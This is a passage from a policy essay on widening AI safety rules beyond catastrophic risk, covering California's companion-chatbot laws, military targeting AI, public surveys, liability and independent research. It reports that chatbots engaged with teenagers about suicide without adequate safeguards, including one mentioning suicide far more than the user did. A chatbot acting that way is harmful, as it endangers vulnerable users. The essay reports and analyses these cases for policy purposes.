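The companies' method has the opposite weakness. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons won't reveal that a lender's software penalises applicants from certain castes. Even a company that added discrimination to its framework might miss this, because many Indians use initials to hide surnames that reveal their caste, and a test designed for American names wouldn't check for that. The two lists overlap so little that each would improve the other, and a risk's absence from one list doesn't show that it is unimportant.

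### People whom ASTRA leaves out

So far, ASTRA covers only education and lending in detail, and leaves other harms, such as hospital software misdiagnosing a patient, to a later version. It also relied on documents and did not yet include interviews with the people affected, so it would probably miss a rejected loan applicant whose story no journalist or researcher told.

The authors say they tied each class to a concrete case, but some entries also read as invented scenarios rather than events. In one, foreign hackers slip false loan records into a lender's training data. This may well happen, but it is a prediction, as are many of the catastrophic risks that the authors set aside as speculative.

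This list also leaves out civilians in war zones. Aggarwal and colleagues exclude the deliberate use of autonomous weapons because the weapon is doing what its designers intended. Yet they include deepfakes that users make deliberately, reasoning that better safeguards could have stopped them. A developer could also build a model that refuses to choose human targets, so by the same reasoning some military uses should probably be included.

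They plan to add healthcare, agriculture and justice, to study users in villages, and to let people report problems through voice notes on WhatsApp. Voice notes could help people who can't read or write to report problems, but only if those people suspect that software, rather than an official, turned them down.

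## How the agenda could be broadened, and at what cost

Developers' lists of catastrophic risks don't include the deaths of teenagers who confided in chatbots, but within two years of the first high-profile lawsuit, bereaved parents had helped get two laws through the California legislature. How they did this suggests why other groups have had less success and which proposals might help those groups.

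### How harm to young chatbot users became law

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots that people talk to as they might to a friend. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide seven months earlier after growing deeply attached to the company's chatbots. Garcia alleged that Character.AI lacked proper safeguards and failed to respond adequately when Sewell mentioned harming himself, according to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026). More families then sued Character.AI, and others sued OpenAI.

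Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. About a week later, his parents, who had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool, searched his phone for signs of bullying and found months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. They sued OpenAI, and in September his father, Matthew, told a Senate subcommittee in written testimony that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had (Raine, 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). Garcia and another mother also testified, as did the American Psychological Association and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

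California's first response was SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, two weeks after SB 53. It requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and to refer users in danger to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report the number of these referrals to the state each year. Unlike SB 53, SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Assembly approved SB 243 by 59 to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

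The families did not get everything that year. The bill still required audits in July, according to the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Companion Chatbots* (2025), but the version Newsom signed doesn't. Hours after signing it, he vetoed a stricter bill. That bill would have kept chatbots away from minors unless companies could ensure the technology wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations, according to the Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026).

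In 2026, SB 1119 brought back audits. The bill, which legislators named Adam's Law, passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. In the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, its sponsors said they had worked "side by side with families and children's advocates".

Adam's Law covers harms far smaller than SB 53's 50 victims. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines a "covered harm" to a child as any of these:

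- foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm;
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

Before releasing a new companion chatbot, an operator must assess these risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them. By default, a child can use the chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. Prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation, and families can sue over some violations, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

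Companies also helped shape the law. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) asked legislators to tie the privacy and discrimination clauses to existing law, and the final text does so. OpenAI publicly supported the bill on the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), but by then supporting it had little downside for the company.

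### What these families had

Many of these families could vote for the legislators they were asking for help. The legislators knew the problem from their own homes, and nobody needed a biologist or a security engineer to explain the danger. At the signing, Democratic and Republican politicians spoke about their experiences as parents.

They also had courts that would hear a claim against the company, whatever its safety policy said. And they had evidence linking the injury to the product, because Adam's phone contained the conversations. Adam's Law will make operators keep records of such conversations for at least three years if they know that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations.

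Parents in Minab suffered an equally visible injury. But they can't vote in American elections, an American court would probably dismiss their claims, and military secrecy prevents them from showing what part, if any, software played.

People inside the United States can lack one of these advantages too. A rejected loan applicant can vote and sue but may never learn that software made the decision. California wrote Adam's Law to protect users in the state, not a child in Nairobi who uses the same chatbot, though a company might give every child the same safeguards because that is simpler.

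### Seven ways to let others in

Most proposals for broadening the agenda address only one kind of exclusion, and most could sit beside the existing rules on catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | Exclusion it addresses | Who could adopt it | Effect on catastrophic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public input on which risks count | Consultation | Legislatures, regulators, developers | None, if it can only add risks |
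| Seats on standards and audit bodies | Consultation | Standards bodies, regulators | None, if core duties stay fixed |
| Reports of smaller harms and harms abroad | Coverage | State legislatures, Congress, the EU | None, with separate staff |
| Testing rules in military purchasing | Coverage | Congress, defence ministries | None |
| Narrower military exemptions | Coverage | Congress, states, the EU | Legislators would have to amend them |
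| Liability under existing law | Remedy | Courts, attorneys general | None, unless a new federal law overrides it |
| Research independent of developers | Coverage, by finding unlisted harms | Governments, universities, foundations | None, unless it depends on releasing dangerous models |

### Asking the public which risks count

Polls are the cheapest way to consult people. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that a few executives and officials are making decisions about AI governance in private, and cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. That support is a strong reason to have standards, but a legislator can't tell from the poll whether the standards should cover pandemics, loans or air strikes.

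*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey on military AI with more specific questions. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the US. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely").

| What the AI does | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
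|---|---|---|
| Informs a decision | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for air strikes |
| Makes recommendations to people | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones and liked the fully autonomous weapon least. Even so, the weapon's average score fell below the middle of the scale only in the UK, where it was 3.89. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support, so most of the disagreement was within countries.

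Jungherr and colleagues then tested which attitudes predicted combined support for the six uses. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 of a point more support for military AI, and each extra point of willingness to use military force with 0.17 of a point more. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference overall, though it lowered support for the autonomous weapon. People who saw more danger in AI were slightly more supportive of military uses, perhaps because they feared that an enemy would have it.

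A lawmaker could reasonably conclude from the survey that limiting fully autonomous weapons would address the public's main worry. The survey is much less useful for regulating a system like Maven. Its question about air strikes did not include an error rate, the review time or who lived near the targets, and Ipsos asked it a month before the strike on Minab. If the answers mostly reflect whether people think AI is good for society, they are little help in judging how many mistaken strikes people would accept.

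Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that their sample left out people in active war zones, including Ukraine. A government could take the survey as public approval for using AI to find targets, even though the sample didn't include people who might live near those targets.

If a small panel of ordinary people spent several days hearing from engineers, operators and survivors of mistaken strikes, it could come closer than a poll to the public decision about acceptable risk that Chauncey Starr had in mind. A panel would cost more and take longer than a poll, and the organisers could still steer it by choosing the witnesses.

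### Seats at the table

Standards bodies turn broad legal duties into instructions that companies can follow. Unlike companies, most charities can't afford to send engineers to years of meetings. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology cites a campaign group's finding that the technology industry dominated Europe's AI standards bodies. Attempts to bring in other groups had not stopped companies from writing the rules for their own products, including rules about people's fundamental rights.

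The body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning may repeat the problem. The companies would fund it to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. They modelled it on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers, but Austin points out that a federal agency oversees that organisation and nothing comparable would oversee the new body. If its board included a representative of benefits claimants, the other members could outvote that person on every standard, and the companies could then describe the standards as the result of wide consultation.

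A seat is worth more if it comes with pay, technical staff and a right to a written answer. Suppose a veterans' group asked a regulator to add misidentified vehicles to its list of risks, and the regulator had to accept or reject the request within six months and publish its reasons. The regulator might still reject the request, but it would have made an open decision that the group could challenge, instead of what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision.

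California has tried something more modest. Under Adam's Law, an operator must test its safety features on representative samples of children and parents every two years, starting by January 2028. It must also describe any child-safety organisation it consulted about how to test for harm. The law doesn't require operators to consult one, although those that didn't would find it awkward to explain why.

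Soldiers could take part in similar tests quite easily, but civilians in a war zone can't do so safely or practically. Nor have those civilians chosen the humanitarian organisations that might speak for them.

### Reports of smaller harms

Matthew Raine complained that OpenAI's systems flagged messages about suicide but the company didn't tell regulators when those users disappeared. SB 53 wouldn't have changed that, because its threshold for reporting is too high.

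Adam's Law will let anyone tell the operator about a danger, and it requires the attorney general to set up a public channel for complaints by January 2028. A frontier law could include both channels and accept reports from any country. California can't investigate a hospital in Ghana, but it could require a company in San Francisco to disclose what it already knows about a death at that hospital.

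The number of reports could become unmanageable. Raine cites an estimate by Sam Altman that as many as 1,500 people a week might discuss suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves. At that rate, reporting each case would produce 78,000 reports a year, full of private conversations, and officials might miss the one that revealed a new fault. SB 243 avoids this by requiring only yearly totals of crisis referrals. Totals suit common harms, but a new or unusual harm needs its own report even if it injures only one person.

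Secrecy makes the agenda harder to broaden. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that companies would write less candid risk assessments if they had to publish them in detail, because lawyers would use them in court. It also opposed letting the attorney general share audits with academics and advocacy groups. Under the signed law, audit reports sent to the attorney general stay confidential, though larger operators must publish a short summary, so families will learn that an audit took place but may not learn what it found.

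A similar arrangement for military AI would hide even more. Developers can't see into some classified systems, so the first report of a mistaken strike would often have to come from the armed forces or from people on the ground. A useful reporting channel would accept photographs and witness statements from outsiders, and someone with security clearance would have to compare them with military records.

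### Testing the whole setting

More reports would help only after something has gone wrong. Dobbe recommends system safety, an older branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents by studying everything around the software, including its users, their instructions, their managers and the other equipment it connects to. On this view, a model can be safe or unsafe only as part of a larger system, just as a brake pedal can be safe or unsafe only once it is fitted to a car.

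Reliability is different from safety, and Dobbe gives examples of each without the other. A face-recognition system that works perfectly can help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aircraft fly safely because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

This fits the Minab case well, because the known failures there were in record-keeping, staffing and what people expected of the software. Testing a language model on its own would have missed all of them.

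A military buyer could apply the approach by starting from an accident it wants to prevent, such as bombing a school, and working backwards to the conditions needed to prevent it. Every target would need a recent image, for example, and a reviewer would need enough time to look at it and the authority to stop the strike. Before the purchase, ordinary crews would try the system on past cases, including ones with outdated labels.

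Congress could require such trials in the annual defence policy bill, and any defence ministry could write them into its contracts. Buyers are entitled to set terms, so this would not require settling whether California or the EU may regulate an army. Both soldiers and civilians would benefit. However, current Pentagon policy favours speed and less independent testing. A commander under attack would need a way to waive the trials, but each waiver should expire so that waivers do not become routine.

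The trials would also be expensive because they might have to be repeated. A change of staff or procedure can make a setting unsafe even when the software stays the same, so testers would have to decide which changes require a new trial. Dobbe goes further, calling safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and recommending simpler, specialised systems for many dangerous jobs. That advice is easier to follow for weapons than for translation or report summaries, which general models now do very well. But the main objection applies even to better models, because an accurate model can still work from an old label.

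System safety could help with catastrophes as well. Whether a chatbot's answer leads to an epidemic also depends on who can buy the materials and how quickly a hospital notices the first patients.

### Narrowing the military exemptions

Purchasing rules depend on the buyer wanting them. Legislators could instead narrow the military exemptions so that developers must assess the risks of military uses they know about. Armed forces would still make their own decisions, and the assessments could stay confidential.

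Congress is the most likely to do this, since a court might block California from trying. To cover strikes that an officer reviews, legislators would have to delete the exemption and add mistakes, such as misidentifying people or protected buildings, to the listed ways a model can cause a catastrophe. To cover a patrol of eight soldiers, they would also have to lower the threshold of 50 victims.

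Governments have recently been much readier to add harms suffered in their own countries to the agenda than to let a civilian body examine their armed forces. In 2026 the EU added rules on sexual deepfakes to its AI Act but kept the exclusion for military AI, and the UN confined its scientific panel to civilian AI.

Reopening a law's definition also gives its opponents a chance to weaken the rest of it. A separate military statute would avoid this and could go to the committees that already oversee the Pentagon.

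### Using laws that already exist

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, thinks policymakers should start with the laws they have rather than with essays by technology executives. Companies are already liable for defective products and for negligence, and consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive practices. In serious cases, prosecutors can charge companies with crimes, and executives can be personally liable.

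Under these laws, victims don't have to persuade anyone to add their injury to a list. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had misled people about ChatGPT's safety and failed to protect children (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). Their complaints also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true.

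The states also want OpenAI to stop developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. A case about children therefore now includes one of the dangers on the developers' own list. A state judge in a consumer case may be poorly placed to decide whether a model is aligned, but the demand suggests that the two agendas need not compete.

Lawsuits can change what companies do. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025, after several families sued. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion and change its products for teenagers to settle a case that states brought in 2023.

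Lawsuits also leave a lot out. Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and four other families in January 2026, but the terms were not available, so other parents couldn't learn much from them. In October, Character.AI declared bankruptcy, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Any family that wins damages from it now will probably have to compete with its other creditors. For a harm as large as a pandemic, no company could pay the damages.

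Liability offers civilians in war the least, because American law bars claims over combat. Congress could pass a new law letting victims of mistaken strikes claim compensation without proving negligence. Khan doesn't think existing law is sufficient either. She also wants Congress to consider compulsory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies.

### Duties that nobody can measure

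The broader a law's list of harms, the more likely it is to include something that an auditor can't check. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that emotional harm to "a reasonable child" is one example, because children differ so much in age, resilience and support at home. It also said that companies subject to EU audit rules had spent millions of dollars on a small pool of qualified auditors, with a new audit beginning as soon as the last one ended. The Chamber represents businesses that would pay for the audits, but its complaint about vague duties is fair.

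New York's chatbot law, signed on 28 October 2026, has the same difficulty. It bans about a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbot conversations with minors, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has emotions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories were broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell where ordinary conversation ends, according to *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). In Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026), the industry group Tech:NYC also complained of "vague language" and said children shouldn't lose access to tools that help them learn.

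Some duties in Adam's Law are easy to check, such as whether a chatbot stops after an hour. Others are harder, because two auditors might well disagree about whether a chatbot's praise was "excessive". Legislators who want to cover a harm that is hard to define could therefore name it in the law and attach duties that can be checked. For example, they could require publishing how often a lender's software rejects qualified applicants from each group, or how often crews using a targeting system miss a deliberately planted error.

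Simple measures can mislead too. If a chatbot does most of its damage in the first 20 minutes, a company could obey the time limit without preventing most of that damage.

### Research that developers don't control

Someone has to find a harm before anyone can measure it. In *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* (2025), Torney told senators that companies' terms of service create legal uncertainty for outsiders who test chatbots. A legislature could protect researchers who test products in good faith, which would cost very little. It could also pay for the research.

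Strauss and colleagues found that universities have largely overlooked the same subjects as companies, so more money wouldn't automatically go to neglected harms. A funder would have to deliberately choose subjects such as targeting errors or caste bias, and ask the people affected what to look for.

The Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 experts in San Francisco in November 2024, came to a similar view. Mozilla and Columbia University organised it before an international AI summit in France. Its proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), found too few ways for the communities most affected by AI to take part. They recommend five directions for research:

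- ways for affected people to contribute;
- filters for harmful content that will keep working as AI changes;
- shared safety tools;
- safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves;
- broader lists of harms.

The participants were researchers, engineers and policy specialists, including some from Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, so the meeting was an example of the gap it described.

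François and colleagues also argue that openness makes AI safer. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, outsiders can study it without permission and adapt its safeguards to their own language and culture. A university in Lagos could test such a model in Hausa and fix the problems it found.

But a developer can't recall published weights, and a user with bad intentions can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody is watching. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore undermine the rules on catastrophic risk. Researchers could instead get supervised access to the most dangerous models and unrestricted access to weaker ones. The company would still control the supervised access unless a public body decided who received it.

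### Attention and time

Defenders of the short list worry most that a few experts would have to cover too many risks. California largely avoided this by dividing the work among different offices. Reports about catastrophic risk go to its emergency office, while the attorney general and the Office of Suicide Prevention deal with chatbots. Hiring for both kinds of work still costs money, and developers' safety staff may have to answer to all three offices.

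Legislators seem to have had room for both frontier AI and chatbots. California enacted SB 53 and SB 243 within two weeks of each other, and New York now has a law on each subject. Under Schattschneider's theory, the larger fear should have pushed out the smaller one, but it didn't. But children's deaths attract unusual sympathy, so other groups can't count on the same treatment.

Broadening the agenda takes time as well. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted legislators to see how SB 243 worked before adding to it. Legislators went ahead with Adam's Law, but most of its duties don't begin until July 2027, and operators have until January 2029 to complete their first audits, almost five years after Sewell Setzer's death. A similar delay would be far more dangerous for rules against an engineered pandemic. Legislators can limit that danger by keeping existing duties in force while they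 consider new ones, and by requiring stronger evidence to remove a risk from the list than to add one.
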